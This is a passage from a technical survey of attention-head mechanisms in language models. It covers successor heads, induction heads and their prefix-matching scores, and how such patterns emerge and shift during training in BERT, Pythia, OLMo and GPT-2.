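With ambiguous words, the attention table at least shows which word supplies the clue. For successor heads, the defining regularity is not in the table at all. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that attend to an item in an ordered sequence and raise the score of the next item, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "February" after "January". The two invented heads below have identical attention weights but different value and output matrices:

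| | Weight on "Monday" | Raises "Monday" by | Raises "Tuesday" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Successor head | 0.90 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

Gould and colleagues therefore ignored attention and, like Elhelo and Geva later, used the value and output matrices to calculate what each head would write if it attended only to one token:

scores for the next token = U WO WV F(eₜ)

Here eₜ is the vector of token t, F is the model's first feed-forward network and U is the table that turns vectors into scores for each word in the vocabulary. Gould and colleagues applied the formula to numbers, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviated names of days and months, and letters. A head passes the test on "Monday" if it scores "Tuesday" above every other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens.

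They found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including members of the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. GPT-2 Large had none by this definition. The test is fairly lenient, since "Tuesday" only has to score higher than the other days, not the rest of the vocabulary.

The strongest successor head in Pythia 1.4B seems to use components shared across sequences rather than a separate list for each. Gould and colleagues broke down its inputs with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents vectors as sums of a few recurring components. They found components that correspond to the last digit of an item's place in its sequence, so "2", "32", "second" and "February" share one. When they replaced the component for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth", the head favoured "eighth". Edits that moved an item forward often worked, succeeding in 89%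 of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits that moved an item backward usually failed, and the method did not work for days or letters, so the components explain only part of what the head does.

On ordinary text, succession accounted for 38% of the same head's total reduction in prediction loss. The head also helped to complete acronyms, copy earlier words and predict larger numbers. Another 29% of the reduction fitted none of these descriptions.

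Xu reports a search for successor heads based on the assumption that such a head, at the last item of a sequence like "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", attends to that item itself. In OLMo 1B, the five best candidates were all in the first layer, and the top one gave 0.98 of its attention to the current token. In OLMoE, the top candidate gave it 0.95. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave only 0.07 to the current token and 0.91 to the previous one, so it looks like a previous-token head.

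The assumption that a successor head attends to the current token is also too narrow for ordinary text. In a numbered list, the model may have to produce "3" long after the "2", so the head has to attend back to the earlier number.

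## Induction heads and the matching of repeated text

A successor head supplies the next item in a sequence that the model learned during training, whereas an induction head copies the next item from earlier in the current text. For example, if the text contains "Ada Lovelace", the induction head supplies "Lovelace" after a second "Ada". This works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training.

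### How two heads complete a repeated string

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in 2021 from the weights of small models that had attention layers but no feed-forward networks. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. Suppose the text is a start marker followed by "kite moss drum kite".

When a text contains "kite moss" and later repeats "kite", two attention heads work together to predict "moss". A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to the vector at "moss" the information that "kite" came before it. At the second "kite", the induction head's query matches keys that contain "preceded by kite", so the head attends to "moss" and copies it, making the model more likely to predict "moss" next.

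The table shows where an invented induction head attends from the second "kite". The head gives a match a score of 6, the start marker 3 and everything else 0.

| Token | Token before it | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | – | 3 | 0.047 |
| kite | start marker | 0 | 0.002 |
| moss | kite | 6 | 0.946 |
| drum | moss | 0 | 0.002 |
| kite | drum | 0 | 0.002 |

At "drum", where nothing matches, the same head gives 0.870 of its attention to the start marker.

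Leaving aside position, layer normalization and the division by √d, the important part of the score is

(WQ eᵢ) · (WK WO′ WV′ eⱼ₋₁)

where WV′ and WO′ belong to the previous-token head, and WQ and WK to the induction head. The score compares the current token with the token before position j, which is why attention lands one step after the earlier copy. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that the identity of the token at position j hardly matters for where the head attends. It matters only for what the head copies.

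The same structure appears in trained weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two layers of one head each to recall which label had followed an item. In the first layer, each position attended to the one before it. The second layer matched the current item against what the first had retrieved to find the label, which the output layer then produced. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a pair of this kind in GPT-2 small, where the output of head 4-11, the previous-token head from Vig and Belinkov's study, contributes to the keys of induction head 5-5.

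### Why the standard construction needs two layers

In a model with one layer, the key for "moss" depends only on "moss" and its position. The last "kite" therefore gives "moss" the same score in "kite moss drum kite" as in "drum moss kite kite", even though "moss" follows "kite" only in the first text. Muşat and colleagues write that the two positions initially share no information.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether this missing information was the real obstacle. They changed the model so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

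new kⱼ = λ kⱼ + (1 − λ) kⱼ₋₁

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which ordinary one-layer models hardly do. The second layer therefore seems to matter because it gives the keys access to the preceding token.

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another way for induction heads to work. An earlier head attends from the second occurrence of a word, such as "kite", to the first and copies its position vector. This could be a duplicate-token head. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one token and attends there. This mechanism also takes two layers, and it depends on position vectors in the residual stream. Models with rotary encoding do not add these vectors.

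### The prefix-matching score

Elhage and colleagues left the exact definition of an induction head somewhat open. Olsson and colleagues later defined it by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the score of the token it attends to (copying).

Most studies measure the first behaviour. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses a start marker at position 0, then N random tokens, then the same N tokens again. Writing α(t, j) for the weight that position t gives to position j, the score is

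PM = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ α(t, t − N + 1), summed over t = N + 1, …, 2N − 1

With N = 4, the text could be "kite moss drum fern kite moss drum fern". An invented head might attend as follows:

| Token in second copy | Position | Target | Weight on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| kite | 5 | moss (position 2) | 0.92 |
| moss | 6 | drum (position 3) | 0.85 |
| drum | 7 | fern (position 4) | 0.30 |

The score is (0.92 + 0.85 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.69. The formula leaves out the last "fern". Evenly spread attention would score 0.145 on this short text, but only about 0.014 with the usual N of 50. A perfect duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy itself, would score 0.

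The number of heads counted as induction heads depends on the cutoff. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) requires a score above 0.3. Balogh found 16 induction heads among the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, in layers 5 to 11 (counting from zero), and 11 previous-token heads in layers 2 to 6. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, requiring a head to be in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying. About 51 of the 1,024 heads pass each test but only seven pass both, so most of the top 5% for prefix matching are not in the top 5% for copying. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both tests by chance.

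*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the prefix-matching score is enough on its own to identify induction heads, because nearly all heads have some ability to copy. That explains why a copying test does not single out induction heads, but it does not show that every head with the right attention pattern copies the tokens it attends to. However, a copying test that measures only a head's direct effect on the output can miss a head whose contribution later layers process further.

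### What repeated random tokens test and what they leave out

A head that attends from "New" to an earlier "York" in a news story may be responding to the repetition or to a link between the two words learned in training. Random tokens rule out the second explanation because they contain no grammar or familiar phrases, and, as *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* notes, the model cannot have memorised them.

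In the standard test with N = 50, the target is always 49 tokens back, so a head that always attended to that distance would get a perfect score without matching any text. This is unlikely in practice, since the strong positional heads that Cheng and colleagues found had much shorter offsets, but varying N would rule it out.

The test also does not distinguish short matches from long ones. The match grows by one token at each position in the second copy, so a head that responds only to matches of two or more tokens misses just the first of the 49 terms and can still score 0.98. Two induction heads in GPT-2 small seem to differ in this way. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) broke down the heads' outputs into recurring components and examined each head's top ten components. Head 5-1 specialised in matches of at least two tokens, while head 5-5 mainly handled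 shorter ones.

When a token repeats in real text, the token after it is often different the second time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measures this with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the context, and reliability is the share of those repeats whose next token is the same as before. In the paper's ten-token illustration, four tokens are repeats and two of those have the same next token as before, so frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5. Both are essentially 1 in the second copy of a random sequence.

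Induction can make predictions worse when earlier text is an unreliable guide to what comes next. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after its induction heads formed. The model got better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

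*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 7B that handles both text and speech tokens, on random text, random speech and a mixture of the two. The distribution of scores across heads was similar for all three, but the strength of the scores varied.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as the difference between the model's loss at the 500th token of a text and its loss at the 50th. This is broader than learning a task from a few examples, which is what many people mean by the term. They studied 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters, and rated their own strongest evidence as follows:

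| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. These heads also contribute in small models with feed-forward networks, but removing a head also disrupts any feed-forward network that uses its output, so it is harder to say how much of the resulting loss is due to the head itself.

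Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their large models. Their evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in these models is mainly that the heads appear suddenly during training, just as in-context learning improves. Both changes could have a common cause. For example, the model might be learning a general ability to combine heads across layers, which would make possible both induction and other mechanisms that use earlier text. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative explanation for large models, which have more heads available for such mechanisms.

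### Matching similar words

To explain most in-context learning, induction heads would have to match similar words or situations as well as identical ones. The mechanism allows this because the dot product of two vectors falls gradually as they become less alike. If another word replaced the first "kite" in the earlier example and lowered the match score from 6 to 4.8, "moss" would still receive 0.84 of the attention.

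Olsson and colleagues described three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test. Two of them also made looser matches.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues gave a translation head the same sentence in English, French and German. At each word of a translation, the head tended to attend to the word in an earlier version that matched the meaning of the translation's next word. This did not always directly raise the score of the right translation, and they suspect that later layers process the head's output.

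The test of the pattern-matching head used lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier positions, though only about a quarter of the lines would be of the right type by chance. These results show that one head can do both exact and looser matching, but they are selected examples that do not show how common such heads are.

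### Induction in ordinary prose

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, which Oskin defined broadly enough to include newlines and the first 64 positions. Of the rest, only 1.7% (about 0.7% of all attention) went to the classic induction target, the token after the most recent copy of the current token. Another 1.7% went to tokens that followed a match in the model's internal state at a middle layer rather than a match between tokens.

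Some heads were much more specialised than the average. Head 18-0 gave 51% of its non-sink attention to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and head 18-2 gave 31%. Induction was the largest category for at most 43 of the 1,024 heads. A small share of attention can have a large effect on predictions, but Oskin did not ablate any heads to measure that effect.

Longer matches drew more attention. Oskin divided the attention on each target by the head's average attention at the same distance, so 1 means no preference:

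| Length of match | All heads | Head 18-0 | Head 20-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.71 | 20.7 | 7.0 |
| Two tokens | 3.80 | 176.3 | 52.3 |
| Three or more | 4.6 | 147.0 | 66.7 |

In 107 heads, a one-token match drew at least three times the usual attention. In 101 of these, longer matches increased the preference by a factor of at least 1.5. The comparison controls for distance but not for the words themselves. Long repeats in a novel are often names or set phrases, which might attract more attention anyway. Still, an effect as large as the one in head 18-0 would be hard to explain unless the head were sensitive to the match.

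A common word usually has several earlier copies, and some heads seem to select among them by context. Oskin compared the copies picked by 16 such heads with those picked by a rule that selects the copy with the longest matching run of tokens. The heads and the rule picked the same copy about half the time. In about a tenth of all cases, the heads' pick correctly predicted the model's next token and the rule's did not. In almost 80% of those cases, the words before the heads' pick did not match the words before the current word at all. At "to pay the", for example, the heads picked the "the" in "to tell the coach", from the same scene, which correctly predicted "coach".

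The heads therefore use more than exact matching, but the figure of almost 80% overstates how often they do. Cases where the heads and the rule differ will naturally tend to have little overlap, and Oskin did not measure how common copies with little overlap were among all the candidates.

Looser matching may also fail over long distances. Oskin hid items in long documents and asked Mistral-7B about them. When the question used the item's own word, the model answered correctly about nine times in ten at a distance of 32,000 tokens. When the question only described the item, such as "the pet" for a cat, the model did at least as well at 1,000 tokens but almost always failed at 32,000. The experiment tested the whole model, so it does not show which heads were responsible.

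### Whether random-token scores predict behaviour on real text

Adler and colleagues surveyed the 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B. Head 15-0 had the highest prefix-matching score, 0.94, while three other heads that stood out in the survey scored between 0.33 and 0.37. Yet on ordinary web text, head 15-0's behaviour depended little on the particular context. Its mean-field deviation, or departure from its average behaviour, was only 0.07 when measured one context at a time, which ranked it 203rd of the 208 heads.

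This is probably because ordinary text rarely contains the repetition that activates the head. Adler and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by giving it 128-token chunks of web text twice in a row. On ordinary text, the deviations of its induction heads were in the bottom third. On the repeated text, four of these heads (5-1, 6-9, 7-2 and 7-10) had the largest increases of all 144 heads, between 0.48 and 0.64. A high score on random tokens therefore predicts a strong response to exact repeats in real text, but does little to predict what the head does on the many tokens that do not continue a repeat.

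Intermediate prefix-matching scores are harder to interpret. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified "name mover" heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence where John gives a drink to Mary. Adler and colleagues report prefix-matching scores of 0.15 to 0.45 for five name mover heads, including two backups. Under a threshold of 0.3, some of them would count as induction heads, even though that sentence has no earlier copy of "Mary" to match.

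### Induction with compressed keys and values

S and colleagues looked for induction heads in their small model with latent attention, using 50 passages of 64 tokens each from simple children's stories instead of random tokens. They identified five induction heads among the 192, all in layer 12 (counting from zero), with scores between 0.19 and 0.25. The three strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10, early enough to supply the first step of the mechanism.

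These scores are not directly comparable with results from random sequences, where every token in the second copy has a match. All five would fall below the 0.3 cutoff in *What Survives the Reset*, but the heads might score higher on the standard test.

S and colleagues suggest that the heads cluster because all heads in a layer share the same compressed vector, which may make it efficient to do induction in one layer. The 16 induction heads that Balogh found in GPT-2 small are spread over seven layers, but the two models differ in size, training data and depth as well as attention design, and the two studies used different tests. S and colleagues also trained only one model, without an ordinary-attention version for comparison. The heads in their model clearly cluster, since no other layer showed a comparable group of high scores, but the cause remains unclear.

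## How the patterns arise during training

Every attention head starts training with random matrices, and gradient descent changes them in whatever direction improves the model's predictions. Some developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Researchers can use these to see when a pattern appears and which abilities the model has at that point. It is harder to show that the pattern causes an ability, and the best evidence comes from experiments that block the pattern while the model learns.

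### Why prediction rewards a useful pattern

A model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev et al., 2026) uses such sentences to study subject-verb agreement in Pythia models. To choose the right verb here, a model has to detect that "keys" is plural, move that information to the last word before the verb, and use it to choose the verb form. An attention head can move the information.

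Suppose a head at "cabinet" gives each of the five words a weight of 0.2. Let vⱼ be the amount by which attending only to word j would raise the log-odds of "are" over "is". The head's actual effect is o = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, and raising the attention score sⱼ changes it at the rate

∂o/∂sⱼ = αⱼ (vⱼ − o)

If v is 2 for "keys", −2 for "cabinet" and 0 for the other words, then o is 0. The rate is 0.4 for "keys" and −0.4 for "cabinet", so a training step that makes "are" more likely raises the score of "keys", the subject, and lowers the score of "cabinet". In "The key to the cabinets", where "is" is correct, the same calculation shows that training again raises the subject's score. All sentences share the same query and key matrices, so the changes that accumulate are those that raise the scores of subjects in general.

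The gradient is zero if v is the same for every word. Training therefore does not move a head towards attending to subjects until other parts of the model mark nouns as singular or plural and can use that information. This dependence may help explain why a pattern can be absent for a long time and then form quickly. Training does not have to produce a subject head, though, because the same information could reach the verb through several heads in turn.

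### The abrupt rise of dependency-like attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained the smaller BERT from three seeds and tracked two scores. The first was the attachment score, which uses the best head for each grammatical relation and which Aoyama and Wilcox later adapted for autoregressive models. The second was accuracy on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and an unacceptable one, such as "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

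They dated the onset of each change by looking for the sharpest upward bend in its curve f:

onset = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

For example, if a score is 20 at one checkpoint, 22 at the next and 45 at the one after, the bend at the middle checkpoint is 23 − 2 = 21. This formula finds an onset even on a smooth curve, so the evidence for abruptness is the shape of the curves. In all three runs, almost all of the rise in the attachment score happened in a brief window. The training loss also fell steeply, over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The attachment score jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply during the later part.

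Accuracy can make a gradual improvement look more abrupt than it is, because it rises only when the right answer overtakes the wrong one. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the attention weight on the correct word and the relative probability of the acceptable sentence, and both still changed abruptly.

The order is therefore well supported in these runs, but it does not show that the attention pattern causes the grammatical ability. Both changes could have a common cause, as could induction heads and in-context learning.

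### Suppressing and encouraging the pattern

To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words, which an automatic parser identifies. For each pair of words i and j, γ is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head plus the largest from j to i in any head. If the strongest weights between "cat" and "chased" were 0.730 and 0.416, as in the first attention table, the pair would add 1.146λ. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it.

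The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and each model was trained further on these tasks before being tested.

| Training | Prediction loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
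| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the pattern lowered BLiMP accuracy from 74% to 67%, and neither the pattern nor the grammatical ability had a clearly visible onset. This is stronger evidence than the order in which the two appeared, because the researchers changed the attention directly and the grammatical ability changed with it. When they shifted the pattern's onset by suppressing it for different lengths of time, the ability still appeared after the pattern.

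The penalty's damage to grammar does not just follow from a higher loss, since the encouraged model predicted missing words much less well than the suppressed one but kept its BLiMP score.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar, but their results don't fully support this. The suppressed model still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary model, so it kept about 70% of the measurable ability. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so the penalty also reduces attention between neighbouring words, and some of the damage could come from a general loss of local context. Training a model with a penalty on attention between grammatically unrelated words at the same distances would help to separate this effect from the loss of the pattern itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause may be something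 closely associated with the pattern.

Encouraging this attention pattern did not improve BLiMP accuracy. Among 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in random seed, those with higher attachment scores did no better on BLiMP or at predicting missing words. A model may need a certain amount of this attention but gain little from more.

With the penalty in place, the loss began to fall steeply at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues argue that the model was learning a competing strategy that relied more on distant context. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps, before this strategy developed, made the syntactic pattern form faster and slightly lowered the prediction loss, although the advantage faded with longer training. Lifting it while the strategy was developing gave the worst results, and after prolonged suppression the attachment score never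 made its usual jump.

### Dating the heads in autoregressive models

Aoyama and Wilcox date a change to the first checkpoint where a score passes a fixed threshold. They use the attachment score for syntactic heads and the prefix-matching score for induction heads. Each of their early checkpoints comes at twice the token count of the one before, so a date can be off by almost a factor of two.

Studies of different Pythia models together give a rough timeline of when the patterns arise. Each Pythia training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so results reported in steps can be converted to tokens.

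| Change | Pythia models | Tokens seen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment score jumps | 70M to 410M | about 0.5 billion | Aoyama and Wilcox |
| First strong induction head | 1B | 1.1 to 2.1 billion | Xu |
| Fastest gain in in-context learning | 70M to 410M | 1 to 2 billion | Aoyama and Wilcox |
| Model learns subject-verb agreement | 410M and 1B | mostly 2 to 4 billion | Yao and colleagues |
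| First-token heads reach 10% of heads | 1B | 1.1 to 6.3 billion | Xu |

The jump in the first row could partly reflect new previous-token heads, which would help explain why induction heads follow soon after. The agreement result is clearer evidence of grammar. At step 512, every model was right on less than 2% of the sentence pairs, because all of them preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of ten 410M models was 96.9%.

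When these heads form depends on batch size as well as the number of training tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer GPT-2-style models with a batch size of 4, and both kinds of head formed by about 64 million tokens, far earlier than in Pythia. But each update covered only about 4,000 tokens, so this took around 15,600 updates, whereas Pythia needs only about 950 to reach 2 billion tokens. Changing the batch size in the two-layer models also changed when the heads formed.

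*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* turns this observation into a formula. For batch size B and context length C, induction heads appear after

updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With a context of 1,024 tokens, the heads should form after about 2,800 updates (46 million tokens) at a batch size of 16, and after about 780 updates (410 million tokens) at a batch size of 512. Larger batches therefore require fewer updates but more text. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

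Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. They did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated word pairs. With batch size and context length held constant, increasing the share of training passages that contained repeated pairs made the heads form faster once they started, but had no clear effect on when they started. When only 30% of passages contained repeated pairs, the heads did not form. These results fit the view that training produces induction heads because copying earlier text improves the model's predictions.

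### How gradients build a two-part mechanism

An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and neither seems useful for copying without the other. Muşat and colleagues showed how gradient descent overcomes this problem in a simplified version of their two-layer label-recall model. The input is N item-label pairs followed by one of the items again. Three learned numbers control the mechanism: α for attention from a label to the item before it, β for matching the final item to the right label, and γ for copying the result to the output.

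They prove that, if all three start at zero and the rest of the model stays fixed, γ grows first, then β, then α:

1. Untrained attention averages everything in the context. The average contains a little of the correct label, so copying from it already beats a blank answer, and γ grows.
2. Once the output layer can copy, attending to the right label pays off. The untrained first layer helps slightly. At each label it averages all the tokens so far, so an item makes up a larger share of the average at its own label than at any later one. This faint trace is enough for β to grow.
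3. With both of these in place, a sharper trace would help a great deal, and α grows quickly.

The last step explains the abruptness. Attending to the previous token in the first layer does little to reduce the loss until the rest of the mechanism can use the result. When Muşat and colleagues trained all 19 of this model's trainable parameters, only these three became large, and the loss fell as they grew. Training only these three gave nearly the same curves.

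In the proof, the time to form an induction head grows with N², so twice as many pairs take about four times as long. In the formula for language models, doubling the context length instead cuts the number of updates by about a third. The two results describe different tasks. Each extra pair in the simplified task is a distraction from a single question, while a longer context in ordinary text provides more predictions per update and more repetitions to learn from. Language models may also build the parts in a different order, since attending to the previous token helps prediction even before any induction head exists.

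### Specialised heads and human reading times

People tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict. To compare language models with human readers, researchers predict reading times from word length and frequency, then add the model's surprisal, −ln P(word | earlier words), and measure how much the prediction improves. As training continues, this improvement first grows and then usually levels off or shrinks, although the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

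Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler had earlier found that models' ability to predict human reading times peaked at about 2 billion training tokens. In three of four reading datasets, Aoyama and Wilcox found that this peak moved with the formation of specialised heads, sometimes to far smaller token counts. The fourth dataset, MECO, did not show the relationship. Predictive ability did not decline in a model without attention layers, but it did in a one-layer model, which cannot form standard induction heads, so these heads cannot be the whole explanation.

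To test whether particular heads caused the decline in fit, Aoyama and Wilcox removed one head at a time and checked whether removing the most specialised heads improved the fit most. In Pythia 70M at 2 billion tokens, the correlation between a head's prefix-matching score and the improvement was 0.7 on one dataset. Across 200 such correlations, most checkpoints showed nothing significant, and the signs tended to be opposite in Pythia and the GPT-2-style models. They also report that no result remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but by the usual formula, a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads easily would. The inconsistent signs are a better reason to doubt that the heads themselves cause the decline.

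They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on one of the two patterns. For syntactic attention, they adapted Chen and colleagues' penalty, and for induction, they penalised attention to the copying target in repeated random sequences. Each penalty suppressed the intended pattern. Suppressing syntactic attention also lowered BLiMP accuracy, and a stronger penalty lowered it further. This extends the BERT result to autoregressive models.

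After 10 billion tokens, the models with suppressed syntactic attention generally fitted human reading times better than the ordinary model. On the Natural Stories dataset, their fit levelled off or kept improving after the ordinary model's began to fall. Suppressing induction gave mixed results and made the fit worse on MECO. Neither penalty prevented the decline in every case. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that forming specialised heads changes what the model learns afterwards. A simpler possibility is that the penalties held back the models' overall progress, which could also keep them closer to the point where fit peaks. Comparing them with models held back in some unrelated way would test this.

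### Heads that change after the ability is in place

Xu followed three larger models, with one training run each, and recorded the first checkpoint at which each milestone appeared.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6B tokens | 23B | 20B |
| At least half of all heads are first-token heads | 300B | 264B | 419B |
| End of training | 300B | 3,048B | 5,117B |
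| Overlap between first and final induction heads | 33% | 33% | 29% |

The dates are upper limits. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads could have formed much earlier. In OLMo, the share of first-token heads rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between two checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but a steady rise could produce the same two percentages. The large gap between the first two rows is more certain, and it suggests that induction heads and widespread attention sinks do not arise in a single event.

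The last row is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set. In Pythia and OLMoE, some of the strongest early induction heads lost the pattern while other heads acquired it. First-token heads kept their pattern once they had it.

The heads responsible for agreement change similarly during training. Yao and colleagues identified these heads by ablation and activation patching. In Pythia 1B, two heads in the last layer accounted for most of the effect at first, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important. None of the models they examined had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. Accuracy stayed high throughout, with a median of 91.7% for the final 410M models.

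A head that loses its pattern may still contribute to the same task. In OLMoE, one early induction head became a duplicate-token head, but removing it from the final model still lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 3.1 percentage points, from only about 5%. In Pythia 1B, by contrast, removing the early induction heads that later became first-token heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 points when they had just formed, but had no measurable effect at the end of training.

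## Consistency across layers, training runs and model families

If the heads that carry a pattern can change within one training run, the pattern may well appear in different heads in a second run. Calling heads "consistent" can mean that every model has heads of a given kind, that those heads sit at similar depths, or that each head in one model has a counterpart in another. These claims need different evidence, and a result that supports one often provides little evidence about the others.

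A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7 of a layer, along with their matrices, leaves the model's output unchanged, so head 3 of layer 5 in one training run has no special connection to head 3 of layer 5 in another. Researchers therefore have to match heads by what they do. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, adds that heads in two models can correspond in when they form and how they connect to other heads.

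### Layers and typical depths

Clark and colleagues compared the behaviour of BERT's 144 heads by calculating the Jensen-Shannon distance between every pair, then drew a map that places similar heads close together. The heads formed several clear clusters, and heads from the same layer were often near each other. This similarity was a little surprising, because other researchers had improved translation models by encouraging heads to differ. It may result from dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training and so may encourage more than one head to do the same job.

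Separator tokens probably account for part of the resemblance. Suppose two heads each give 0.6 of their attention to a separator and the remaining 0.4 to completely different words. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.4 × ln 2, or 0.28, which is 40% of the maximum. In BERT's layers 6 to 10, where more than half of the attention goes to separators, heads can look alike even if the rest of their attention goes to different words.

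Some heads in the lowest layers give at most about 10% of their attention to any one word, so their output is close to a plain average of the whole passage.

The table compares BERT with later autoregressive models. It gives each layer as a percentage of the model's depth, so the sixth of 12 layers is at 50%. The BERT figures come from Clark and colleagues, those for GPT-2 small from Balogh, and the rest from Xu.

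| Pattern | BERT | Later autoregressive models |
|---|---|---|
| Broad attention | Lowest layers | – |
| Next token | 8% to 50% | Impossible with a causal mask |
| Previous token | 17% to 67% | Strongest head at 25% to 75% in six models |
| Earlier copy of the same token | – | 8% to 17% in GPT-2 small |
| Best head for a grammatical relation | 33% to 75% | Little direct evidence |
| Best head for coreference | 42% | – |
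| Default token | Separators at 50% to 83%, punctuation in the deepest layers | First token, from the third layer up |
| Induction | – | 50% to 100% in GPT-2 small, 19% to 81% in three models with about a billion active parameters |

Most of these head types appear across a wide range of layers. Duplicate-token heads are near the bottom of GPT-2 small, but previous-token and induction heads can appear at almost any depth. Xu describes previous-token heads as concentrated in the lowest four layers, yet the strongest one in OLMo 1B and in OLMoE is well above those layers.

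The order of connected heads is more consistent than their depth, because the standard induction mechanism requires a previous-token head to come before the induction head but leaves a lot of freedom about which layers they are in. In OLMo 1B, the strongest previous-token head is in the twelfth of 16 layers, above two of the model's three main induction heads, so it cannot supply the information those two need. The next three strongest previous-token heads are in the first two layers and can supply it.

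### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

Trott measured attention to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), using nine runs of each size that differed only in their seed. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve, fitted to the strongest head in every run, explained 95% of the variation.

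Growth curves from pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, so the shared timing is better evidence of consistency than these correlations.

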